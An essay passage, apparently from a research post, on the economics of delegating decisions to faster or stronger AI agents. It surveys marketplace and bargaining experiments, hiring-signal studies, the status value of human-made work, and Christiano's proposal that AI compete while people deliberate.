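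Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage. That is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth for the future and let it grow as fast as the AI's, but too optimistic if they save only a tenth of their income each year. At a 5% return, their wealth grows by 0.5% a year and the AI's by 5%. Over a century, the AI's share of all wealth rises from 1% to 45%, even though humans have the same investment opportunities.

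However, a fast decision-maker can still fall behind a slow one by spending more. Suppose the fast one earns 20% a year and spends three-quarters of those earnings, while the slow one earns 10% and saves it all. Starting from 100 units each, the fast one has 163 after ten years and the slow one 259. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly suggest that people who care as much about the future as about the present could come to control most resources because they save more, but warn that there may not be time for this if the most important decisions are made early.

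In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that humanity could lose much of the future's potential value even if AI gained only a one-time advantage. People who spend 90% of their resources on the present get what they want at the time, but after more thought they might conclude that they should have cared far more about the future. Christiano replied that he too was worried about people failing to understand or care about the long term. This is a particular problem for people who deliberate slowly, because others may take the resources they need before they work out what they want.

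A group may also be unable to copy some of its rivals' strategies without giving up its own goal. A rival that wanted only to spread could burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. A group that wanted to fill the galaxy with forests could do the same, but it would then have little left to grow them.

### What does a year's delay cost?

Someone who values the whole future of space could lose very little by waiting. Christiano has estimated that delaying space settlement by a year would reduce its value by about a billionth. An estimate of about this size is plausible because stars like the Sun shine for billions of years, so a civilisation that starts a year later misses only a tiny fraction of the energy it could have used. The estimate leaves out the people Bostrom's model includes, who die during the year but would have lived far longer if the world had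 moved faster.

The estimate applies when everyone waits together. If only one party waits, the stars lose no more energy than if everyone had waited, but someone else may own them. Suppose two fleets travel from Earth at the same speed, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. If one fleet leaves a year late and nothing goes wrong for the other, the late fleet gets nothing.

Random variation in travel times weakens this result. If each fleet's travel times vary with a standard deviation of one year, the late fleet still reaches about 24% of the stars first. If the standard deviation is 100 years, as it might be for journeys that take thousands of years, it reaches 49.7% of them first instead of 50%. This loss is small, but it is more than five million times the billionth that each party would lose if both waited.

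Property rights matter even more. If the parties agreed on their shares before anyone left, and everyone respected the agreement, one party could wait a year without losing its share. Christiano thinks that speed would matter at first mainly for claiming nearby stars on a first-come, first-served basis, but that people will probably abandon that rule before they settle space. If they keep it, a party that waits alone could lose stars to those who leave earlier, even though everyone would lose little by waiting together.

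### What will people want once they are rich?

How much of this matters depends on how many people will have linear preferences. As people get richer, they buy enough of the things they soon tire of and spend the rest on whatever they still want more of. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who make the big decisions after highly advanced AI arrives to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. Linear preferences could then guide most of their spending, even though few people today want galaxies and most might seem content with a small part of what a rich civilisation could offer.

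Suppose a person gets *c*/(*c* + 1) satisfaction from spending *c* units on comfort, plus 0.01 from each unit spent on something they never tire of. They spend the first nine units on comfort, because each adds more than 0.01, and the rest on the other thing. With nine units or fewer, they behave exactly like someone who wants only comfort. But if a faster rival reduces their share from 50 units to 30, their satisfaction falls by 15%, from 1.31 to 1.11, compared with about 1% for someone who wants only comfort.

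The insatiable wish could be altruistic, such as ending poverty and then creating more good lives. This gives some reason to hope that very rich people will spend most of their money on others. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that selfish wishes can be linear too. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves. Others might have positional wishes, such as owning more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival.

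Moorhouse and MacAskill cite today's billionaires as evidence that wealth doesn't automatically make people generous. They put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that wealth correlates very little with the share of it that people give away, and that the correlation may be negative within rich countries.

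The 6% figure depends on the assumed return. With a 3% return it would be about 10%, and with an 8% return about 4%, though both are still low. A more serious problem is that billionaires don't necessarily spend on themselves the money they don't give away this year. They may reinvest it and donate it later, leave it to their children or use it to keep control of their companies. Giving can also remove people from the sample, since someone who gives away enough of a fortune is no longer a billionaire.

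Even with perfect figures on present giving, we might learn little about how people would give if they had vastly more money. Suppose someone spends up to $1 billion a year on personal wishes and would give away everything beyond that. With $5 billion and a 5% return, they earn $250 million a year and give nothing. If they became a thousand times richer, they would earn $250 billion a year and give away more than 99% of it. Someone with the same $5 billion who planned to spend everything beyond the first billion a year on shrines would also give nothing now. Moorhouse and MacAskill say only that the evidence "weakly suggests" that much greater wealth won't make people give away a much larger share of it.

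The answer also affects when it is easiest to divide resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who bargain now might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, but people who are already very rich would be much harder to satisfy. In the example of comfort and an insatiable wish, nine units provide 90% of the comfort anyone could have. Someone with two units might be delighted to get nine, while someone with 50 would see dropping to nine as a disaster.

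Abundance does least to satisfy people who want more art than a rival has. If two people have ten galaxies each and want only to be ahead, both may fill all ten with art. If they had a hundred each, they might fill those too and still be level. If one pauses to consider whether so much art is a good idea, the other takes the lead.

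## Do people with faster or stronger AI already gain at others' expense?

People have begun to let AI systems buy, sell, bargain and write job applications for them. A few experiments and records from a large online job market show what happens when some people's systems are stronger or faster than others'.

### Strong and weak agents in an office market

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), its AI model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. AI agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. Each employee had $100 to spend, and afterwards they exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents made 186 deals worth just over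 $4,000.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings but no real exchange. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models of the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Nobody knew which model they had.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equally good |
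|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 more | 3.0% |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 less | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

Two extra deals is a lot, since people averaged fewer than six each. The price differences are also substantial, at a fifth or more of the $12 median. But the agents chose whom to trade with, so part of the price effect may come from finding better opportunities rather than from better haggling.

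People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance. A survey this small could miss a modest preference. Still, people who don't realise they are getting worse deals have little reason to pay for a better model, so they may feel less pressure to keep up than their losses would justify. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

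### Dividing the gain from a trade

One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. If the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $100, the trade creates a gain of $70 at either price. At $38 the seller gets $8 and the buyer $62, while at $65 each gets $35. The stronger agent gets the seller another $27 at the buyer's expense, but both are still better off than if they hadn't traded.

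If both sides have the stronger model, their advantages almost cancel. Anthropic estimates that two Opus agents would settle on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents. If everyone upgraded, buyers and sellers would therefore split the gain about as they did before. If the stronger model cost more, they could end up in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two rivals who both delegate.

It is harder to tell whether the extra deals come at others' expense. When one agent buys the only snowboard, another buyer misses out. But an agent that finds a trade nobody else would have found makes two people better off and may harm no one.

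Project Deal tested the effect of having stronger AI, but not the effect of human delay. Every agent acted without review, so nobody was showing restraint, and the software gave the agents turns at random, so no agent could gain by being faster. A review might have stopped one employee's agent from buying him the same snowboard he already owned.

### When the first reply wins

Speed mattered far more in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built mainly by researchers at Microsoft. Some AI agents shopped for customers, while others sold for Mexican restaurants or contractors. Customers gained from an order only if it met all their requirements, and they gained more the less they paid. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller ones that anyone can download. The larger version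 had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

When the researchers gave the shopping agents the three best-matching businesses, the best models chose almost as well as possible. But all the models strongly favoured whichever business replied first. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues found that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which outweighed every other competitive factor they measured. The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the strongest models.

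The 10 to 30-fold figure compares how often agents took early and late proposals. It doesn't measure how much worse a fast business's offer could be and still be accepted. The advantage was also smaller for some models. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5.

This habit can hurt customers as well as slow businesses. When the agents got a hundred search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor offers early and accepted them.

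Suppose three equally good contractors compete for 100 jobs, and each is equally likely to reply first, so each gets about 33. One then starts checking every quote before she sends it, so she always replies last. If every customer's agent chose as GPT-4.1 did, she would get 13 jobs, and her two rivals would share the 20 she lost. With most of the other models, she would get almost none. Her quotes might contain fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't help her if the customers' agents had stopped looking by the time her quotes arrived.

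### Will buying agents learn to wait?

Every model Bansal and colleagues tested had the bias, so they think it may come from a deeper limitation in how language models handle offers that arrive one after another. Nobody seems to have repeated their reply-time test with models released in 2026. Some newer experiments on related behaviors have had mixed results.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels and swapped the order of the options. Only five models, all small, nearly always picked the hotel listed first. Most of the other 23 responded to price and quality. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shopping agents strongly favoured what they saw first. In both studies the agents chose from a list, which is easier than turning down a decent offer when a better one might not come.

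*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in simulated trading influenced agents on both sides of the market, even those who hadn't yet made an offer and were free to ignore it. Being first can therefore affect the price as well as who gets the deal.

Training seems to help. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an AI seller faced three buyers whose opening bids were all close to $10. Before training, it pursued the highest bidder, who could pay only $25, and never found out that another buyer could pay $40. After training, it tried the list price of $34.99 on all three before choosing one.

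A market can also make reply times irrelevant. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests a market in which four sellers bid at the same time without seeing each other's offers, and the customer takes the best one. If customers' agents collected quotes for an hour before choosing, a contractor who needed twenty minutes to check her quote would not be at a disadvantage.

When offers stay open, AI agents' rush to accept the first one looks like a flaw that better training or a short wait could fix. Speed will still matter when waiting does harm. Someone with a burst pipe, for example, may sensibly hire the first competent plumber to answer. Speed can also decide who gets the best house in the street or a bargain in the financial markets.

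### What happens when everyone's application is polished?

Rank matters more directly when many people apply for one job. On Freelancer.com, an online market for short-term work, jobs in two popular categories attracted an average of about 50 bids, each consisting of a price and a short letter.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied these letters for coding jobs. Before language models, a letter tailored to the job was a useful signal of ability, because writing one took effort and able workers found it easier. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring about as much as a $26 discount, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250.

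After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored cover letters. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job successfully. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time on them.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which letters carried no information. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. This was partly because able workers tended to ask for more money, and employers could no longer tell whether they were worth it. Average wages fell by 5%, but the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%. Able workers therefore lost much more than the market as a whole.

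This simulation assumes that nothing replaces the letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what employers on the same platform actually did. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on some of its paid plans a button that wrote a tailored letter. Cui and colleagues analysed 5.8 million bids from before and after the launch, and measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job description.

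Workers used the tool for about 17% of bids after the launch. It most improved the letters of those who had previously written generic ones, which narrowed the gap between good and bad writers. The link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback, meaning a message from an employer who wants to talk, weakened by 52%. Employers gave more weight to workers' past reviews instead, and the link between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22%. Wages and the share of jobs filled hardly changed.

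### Who moves up and who moves down?

Workers with long records of good reviews gained. People who had written generic letters could also gain, but only while employers still trusted tailored letters. Good writers with few reviews had the most to lose, and newcomers are most likely to be in that position. This resembles Wang's model of research assistants, in which AI makes polished routine work a weaker sign of ability.

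People who wrote letters without the tool were affected too. Employers couldn't see who had used it, and the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% even for letters written without it. Some of those applicants may have used other AI systems, such as ChatGPT. But someone who still spent an evening on each application suffered a positional externality, losing part of the benefit because other people could now produce a similar letter in seconds.

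This careful writer may have lost a good deal from other people's delegation but only a little from her own restraint. If she starts using the tool, employers won't go back to trusting tailored letters, so she can gain only whatever advantage it still gives its users. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the tool brought about four extra callbacks per thousand applications, on top of roughly 74, and even this result depends on fragile assumptions.

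College admissions are a similar contest, but school leavers have no record of satisfied employers to show. Galdin and Silbert cite research by Gandil and Leuven which found that essays provide important information about applicants. If AI makes essays less informative, colleges may rely more on grades and test scores, which would hurt applicants whose essays were the strongest part of their application. Cui and colleagues warn that losing a written signal could do more harm in admissions than on Freelancer.com because colleges may have less to replace it with, but neither study measured this.

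### Does it pay to stop reviewing?

Most people who used the letter-writing tool barely reviewed its work, and they sent more than three-quarters of its letters within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given an average chance of 0.44%. People may spend longer on jobs that suit them, so Cui and colleagues don't treat the editing as the cause. But the result gives no sign that a few minutes of review puts an applicant at a disadvantage.

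The closest thing to a direct comparison of reviewed and unreviewed delegation is a bargaining experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played one game with each of three kinds of AI help:

- an adviser suggested moves that the player could accept, change or ignore;
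- a coach commented on moves that the player had already drafted;
- a delegate made moves that the player couldn't veto.

All three used the same model, and players could choose on every turn whether to use it.

In an earlier experiment without AI, groups had achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, and the adviser raised it by less than 1. The increase with the delegate is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Only 19% of players said they would choose the delegate for another game, compared with 44% for the adviser.

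The adviser's proposals were about as good as the delegate's when they led to a trade. But players changed 29% of the adviser's proposals before sending them, and their changes made the trade smaller more often than larger. Players had only 60 seconds to prepare each proposal, and the AI took more than 10 of those to answer. People with much more time to review a proposal might have improved it.

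The experiment doesn't measure the penalty for restraint, because everyone in a game had access to the same kind of help, so no player who reviewed an adviser's suggestions faced a rival with a delegate. The closest comparison is with players who had access to the delegate but never let it make a proposal. They scored 0.218 on average, compared with 0.201 for players who did use it and 0.179 for players in the earlier games without AI, so they don't seem to have lost anything by holding back. The delegates' proposals may have created better trades for everyone, though skilled bargainers may also have been more likely to play for themselves.

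AI doesn't always bargain better than people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models achieved similar total gains.

Zhu and colleagues say that few experiments have studied AI help in settings where one person's choices affect what others can get. Even fewer, and possibly none, have had a person who reviews the AI's work compete for a single prize against a rival who doesn't.

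### What review adds in other tasks

Much more evidence comes from tasks without a rival. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one case the AI was right 73% of the time, the person 55% and the two together 69%.

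*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reports the same pattern in six medical settings, where clinicians did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI by itself. But it also cites a coding test in which people and AI together solved 31% of the problems, compared with 19% for people alone and less than 1% for the AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI answered 82% of quiz questions correctly. Even someone who always knew which of a team's AI systems to trust would have got only about three-quarters right.

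Human review improves decisions only if people catch more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI system gets 90 decisions out of 100 right, and its user corrects five of the ten mistakes but reverses three correct decisions. The number of correct decisions rises to 92. If a better system gets 98 right, and the user corrects one of its two mistakes but again reverses three correct decisions, the number falls to 96. As AI improves, people will therefore have to overrule it more selectively for their review to be worth the time.

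In a contest, taking time to review AI's work can also mean losing to a faster rival. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) ran AI agents on the challenges from a live competition. The best agent would have placed second among the top ten human teams, and it needed only about a fifth of the time. The best human team would still win if the prize went to the highest score, but it might lose to the agent if the prize went to the first to finish a given number of challenges. In a data-science competition, *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) found that the strongest entries combined human judgement with AI. That suggests people can still review AI's work and win when quality counts for more than speed.

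### Is any of this about status?

The evidence that stronger AI gets people better deals is fairly good, because Anthropic randomly assigned its models to people who were trading things they owned. The evidence on speed is weaker, since it comes from simulated customers and models released in 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on giving up review is weaker still.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns status. The bike's seller wanted money, the contractor wanted work, and the letter writers wanted to be hired. The hiring studies involve rank, but only as a means to getting a job. None of these experiments tested whether people with weaker or slower AI lose social status.

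*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a closer test, in which people lost by appearing to use AI. The 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. At least two players had to agree, so two could leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the researchers labelled some as human and others as AI.

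In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less per round. When people faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals gave the supposed AI about 2.5 points on average and the supposed human about 3.3. The gap was much the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. Godazgar and colleagues can't tell whether players thought less of AI or expected it to accept less, and only the first would be a matter of status. Either way, a delegate known to be AI may have to bargain better than a human to earn the same amount for the person it represents. The players in *Choose Your Agent* avoided this problem because nobody could see who was using AI.

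## When does doing without AI raise a person's standing?

In the bargaining experiment, players offered less to an opponent they believed was an AI. Some contests go further and reward people for working slowly or by hand. If such contests are common, people who care about rank don't always have to delegate, because they could lose the admiration they wanted by using a faster system.

### Leisure and busyness as signs of rank

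The economist Thorstein Veblen described a contest of this kind in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). Gentlemen in aristocratic societies showed their rank by doing no useful work, which Veblen called conspicuous leisure. Idleness impressed people because only the rich could afford it. But nobody could watch a gentleman all day, so he needed lasting evidence of his idleness. Veblen thought that polished manners and a knowledge of dead languages provided it, since they take years to acquire and don't help anyone earn a living.

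A sign like this works only while it costs too much for people who lack the quality it signals. Say that being thought rich is worth 20 to anyone, and that a year without work costs a rich person 5 and a poor person 40. Only the rich take the year off, so anyone idle must be rich. If AI systems earned everybody a good living, a year off might cost each person only 5. Everyone would then take it, and idleness would no longer show who is rich.

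Idleness has already lost some of its prestige. In 2017, Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan reported that Americans gave higher status to a man who worked long hours than to one with a life of leisure, while Italians did the opposite. They argue that a busy person seems to have skills that are in demand. Holthoff and Scheiben (2019), in *Conspicuous Consumption of Time*, replicated the findings in Germany, but also found that travel, cultural events and dining out raised perceived status even more than busyness at work. These activities take money and taste as well as free time, so the Germans may not have been admiring leisure itself.

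None of this does much to raise the standing of the house buyer who waits overnight before each bid. He doesn't look idle or in demand, and neighbours who notice may conclude that he can't afford a better system. His restraint can raise his standing only if they know he could have delegated and chose not to. Where people admire busyness, an AI system that saves time could itself become a mark of status.

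### Why human work could become a luxury

Veblen also explained why people might prize things made without machines, even though he conceded that machine-made goods usually suit their purpose better. Hand work takes more labour, which shows that the owner can afford the waste, so "the marks of hand labor come to be honorific". Some shirtmakers will embroider a customer's initials on a machine-made shirt, which makes it look more like a tailor's work.

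This logic could go much further if AI made production very cheap. If everyone owned a machine that made any object for free, nobody could impress anyone with designer shoes, because everyone else could have the same pair. People who still wanted to outrank others would look for something the machine couldn't supply. Each person would still have only 24 hours in a day, so a jacket that took a tailor 40 hours to make would show that its owner could command that much of someone's time. The tailor would want to be paid in something equally scarce, such as other people's work. On this argument, paid work survives however good the machines get, because customers want it for the human time it takes.

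But they wouldn't value everyone's time equally. If a famous cook's hour exchanges for 50 of a gardener's, the cook can buy far more of other people's time than the gardener. The argument also assumes that people will keep displaying rank through what they buy, when they could compare wit, strength or good works instead. And it fails if machines can copy people well enough that nobody minds the difference.

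Some evidence suggests that bidders already see human work as harder to copy. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints with descriptions that varied in how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to that of AI-generated work.

Imas attributes this gap to a sense that AI-generated work is endlessly reproducible, however few copies the seller announces. A general dislike of AI art can't easily explain it, because each percentage compares prints of the same origin. The size of the gap is uncertain, since Imas doesn't give the number of bidders or a margin of error.

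### Will people spend more on human services?

Imas bases a forecast on this taste for exclusivity. As machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people can afford more. He expects them to spend a growing share of their income on what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the human provider. This sector includes bespoke tailors and live performers, but also teachers, nurses and childcare workers.

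Imas's precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2%. People didn't eat less, but they spent their growing incomes on other things, and workers moved to the industries that provided them. He cites an estimate by Diego Comin and colleagues that rising incomes account for more than 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changing prices for about a quarter.

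A household with an income of 100 might spend 80 on machine-made goods and 20 on human services. If AI then cuts the price of the goods by three-quarters and the household buys 50% more of them, it pays 30 for them and has 70 left for human services. But if companies also invent new machine-made goods and the household spends 50 on those, it again has 20 left for human services.

The economist Philip Trammell makes this objection in a comment on Imas's essay. He argues that rich people seem to have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, he says, yet they spend almost nothing on performers, presumably because there are so many new things to buy. Imas allows that labour's share of all income may shrink, and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy.

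Even if he is right, much of this spending will have little to do with rank. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, by Imas's count. A patient who wants a human nurse for her kindness doesn't mind if the neighbours have one too. Growth in these jobs would therefore be poor evidence that people gain status by doing without AI.

### Do people pay for what they praise?

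In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI-generated equivalent, but people may behave differently in practice. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) showed 654 people part of a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, and measured how much money and effort they would give to read the rest. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but they were about as willing to pay and work to finish it.

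Other research also finds lower ratings for work made with AI. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants thought less of creative writing when they believed an AI model had written it or even helped. Columbia Business School describes research in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less than art labelled as human-made, with work labelled as a collaboration in between. An artist who reviews and reworks AI output may therefore get more credit than one who leaves everything to the system, but less than one who refuses to use it.

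Part of the credit for working without AI depends on comparison with machines. According to Columbia Business School, people did not value the same picture more highly when nothing in the experiment mentioned AI. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* likewise reports that people saw more of the human artist's contribution in a joint work after they had considered art made by AI alone. The prestige of working without AI is partly positional, because the label "made without AI" would set nobody apart if every artist gave up AI.

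### Can buyers and judges tell?

Researchers in these experiments told participants whether a human or AI had made the work, but outside the laboratory people often have to guess. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people tried to identify the human-made pictures in a set of 50, 26 of which were AI-generated. The median respondent got 60% right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Image generators have improved since then, so the task is probably harder now.

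People were also 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Even among the respondents who disliked AI art most, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60% of those who liked it most. In every group, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI-generated picture that they believed a human had made. In a separate experiment, 230 readers of poetry rated AI-written poems higher than human ones and, again, tended to think that a human had written the poems they preferred.

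Chen and colleagues can't tell whether believing a work is human-made makes people enjoy it more, or enjoying it makes them believe it is human-made. Either way, an artist who secretly uses AI to make more appealing pictures can receive the prestige meant for artists who work without it.

Someone who can tell human work from AI work 60% of the time will be misled even more often where AI work is common. Suppose only ten of 100 pictures for sale are human-made. A buyer with that accuracy will recognise six of them, but will also mistake 36 of the 90 AI-generated pictures for human work. Of the 42 pictures the buyer thinks are human-made, only one in seven is.

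Such confusion can drive human artists out of the market. De Cooman (2023), in *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market*, warns that buyers who can't tell whether a work is genuine will pay according to the average probability that it is. With the 62% discount, a picture worth 100 as human work is worth 38 as AI work. A buyer who thinks the two are equally likely will offer 69, so a painter who needs 80 to keep working has to stop. As these painters leave, a larger share of the pictures on sale come from AI, and the price drops towards 38. The letter writers on Freelancer.com had a similar problem once employers stopped trusting tailored letters.

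### What would count as proof?

AI makes things ever more cheaply, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that checking them still takes scarce human time. The paper therefore predicts that profits will shift to those who can supply proof. It also predicts that people will keep earning money from work valued for status and human connection, and from reliable evidence of where things came from. A bowl with good proof that a potter made it could then be a luxury, even if an identical bowl without the proof cost almost nothing.

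One form of evidence the paper refers to is cryptographic provenance, in which a digital signature can show which camera or account a file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. The signature doesn't show who had the idea, so a novelist could copy out a chapter that an AI system wrote, sign the file and have a valid signature.

Copyright might provide another kind of certificate. *The OnlyFans Economy*, a law review essay, argues that intellectual property law will focus less on encouraging people to create things and more on identifying their source, because AI makes creation cheap and leaves verification scarce. An article from Purdue University suggests that if authorities protect only work with human involvement, and buyers can see the authorities' decisions, buyers will expect more human input and pay more for it. But the authorities would still need a way to check applicants'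 claims.

They would also have to decide what counts as human-made. De Cooman thinks authentication could protect the art market but points out that a choice between "human" and "machine" is too simple. One painter may ask an AI system for a colour scheme, and another may paint over a picture the system composed. A useful certificate would have to list the steps the person did without help, and someone would have to be able to tell which steps those were.

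### How chess keeps engines out

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human. People still follow human tournaments and admire the winners. The rules forbid players to consult a chess program during a game, and organisers of major events use measures such as metal detectors and delayed broadcasts to prevent it. In 2019, the grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught with a phone in the toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg. The international chess federation took away his title and banned him for six years.

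Chess tournaments can enforce a ban on engines because a game takes place in one room, within a few hours and in front of witnesses. Live music and athletics have the same advantage. Online chess is harder to police. Websites can compare a player's moves with an engine's, but someone who gets help with only one critical move leaves little trace.

By contrast, the main federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, allows engines. Nobody can watch a player at home for months. At the highest level, almost every game is now a draw. Engines now do most of the thinking in the form of chess that once gave the most room for human deliberation.

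Even tournament chess, which rewards people for playing well without AI, bans engines only during games. Grandmasters use engines to prepare, and one who refused would probably fall behind, because they would keep facing openings that rivals had analysed at home.

### Does the admiration reach people who need it?

A chess player or a tailor earns admiration by doing something, whereas the owner of a handmade table earns it by buying something. In the earlier example of unequal growth, the person who delegated had more than twice as much after ten years as the one who reviewed every decision. If both want the only table that a famous joiner will make this year, the delegator can easily outbid the other. A fashion for human-made things therefore rewards makers who do without AI, but gives buyers another reason to delegate the work that earns their money.

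Imas's forecast also depends on customers having enough to spend. In earlier work, he showed that an economy could shrink if the owners of capital already had all they wanted and displaced workers couldn't afford to buy anything. He now thinks the wish for exclusive things makes this less likely, because that wish is hard to satisfy and keeps the rich spending. Their spending could give the joiner a good living, but it wouldn't help a slow buyer who has to bid against the rich.

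People can avoid bidding for positional goods by giving their own time. Someone who spends Saturday cooking for friends doesn't need to be rich, and guests who come into the kitchen can see who is doing the work. But people whose AI systems earn their income may have more free time to give.

In much of business, customers have little reason to ask how a product was made. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers in an online image marketplace. Typical buyers are writers who want a picture for a blog post and firms that need one for a pamphlet, which gains little from a picture that took a week to paint. Samuel Goldberg, one of the researchers, calls the possibility that AI will squeeze humans out of such markets "a real policy concern".

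The two-person contest gives an idea of how much admiration would be needed elsewhere. The penalty for restraint there was 11 when the rival delegated, so admiration would have to be worth more than 11 to make holding back the better choice against such a rival. Delegating against a restrained rival brought an extra 29, so admiration would have to be worth more than 29 to keep both people from delegating. If it is worth between 11 and 29, one person delegates and the other holds back. If people admire restraint only when the rival delegates, no amount of admiration will keep both restrained, because neither is admired when both hold back.

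Politicians might win some votes by writing their own speeches, if voters cared and believed them. Getting credit for careful thought is much harder. Unlike a chess player, a minister who spends a month considering a treaty without AI has no opponent or arbiter present to confirm it, and most people will notice only that the decision is late. Proof of how the month was spent might impress voters, but a rival government that had used the time to gain an advantage would have no reason to give it up.

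## Can people let AI compete while they deliberate slowly?

The minister who takes a month over a treaty would lose less if an AI system could protect the country's position in the meantime. Paul Christiano proposed something similar for people in general in 2021, where AI systems would compete while their owners took as long as they liked to decide what to do with the winnings. This is the third grade of restraint that was open to the house buyer.

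Christiano uses "competition" to mean activities such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Deliberation includes thinking about what one wants, learning about the world and working out disagreements. Someone who is deliberating will delegate to an AI only when they trust its judgement more than their own, while someone under pressure to compete will delegate to whichever AI is available first. Christiano fears that faster competition will push people to delegate to the first available AI and leave them with whatever values help them win.

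Two rivals who agreed to stop competing while they deliberate would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. Christiano doubts that people could manage this soon, so he suggests letting AI compete while people deliberate. Each rival's AI earns money, defends its owner and builds up flexible influence. The owners needn't take part in this, because their own efforts would soon be tiny compared with the AI's. When they know what they want, they tell their systems how to use the influence. Without AI, people can compete first and deliberate later, but years of competing will have changed them by then.

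In the earlier example of unequal growth, the person who reviewed every decision had 259 units after ten years, and the one who delegated had 619. Suppose a third person lets AI do all the earning but gives up one percentage point of growth a year for a more carefully tested system. After ten years, during which she has had time to think, she has about 569 units. That is 8% less than the person who delegated, compared with 58% less for the person who reviewed every decision.

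### Can owners trust the AI and keep what it earns?

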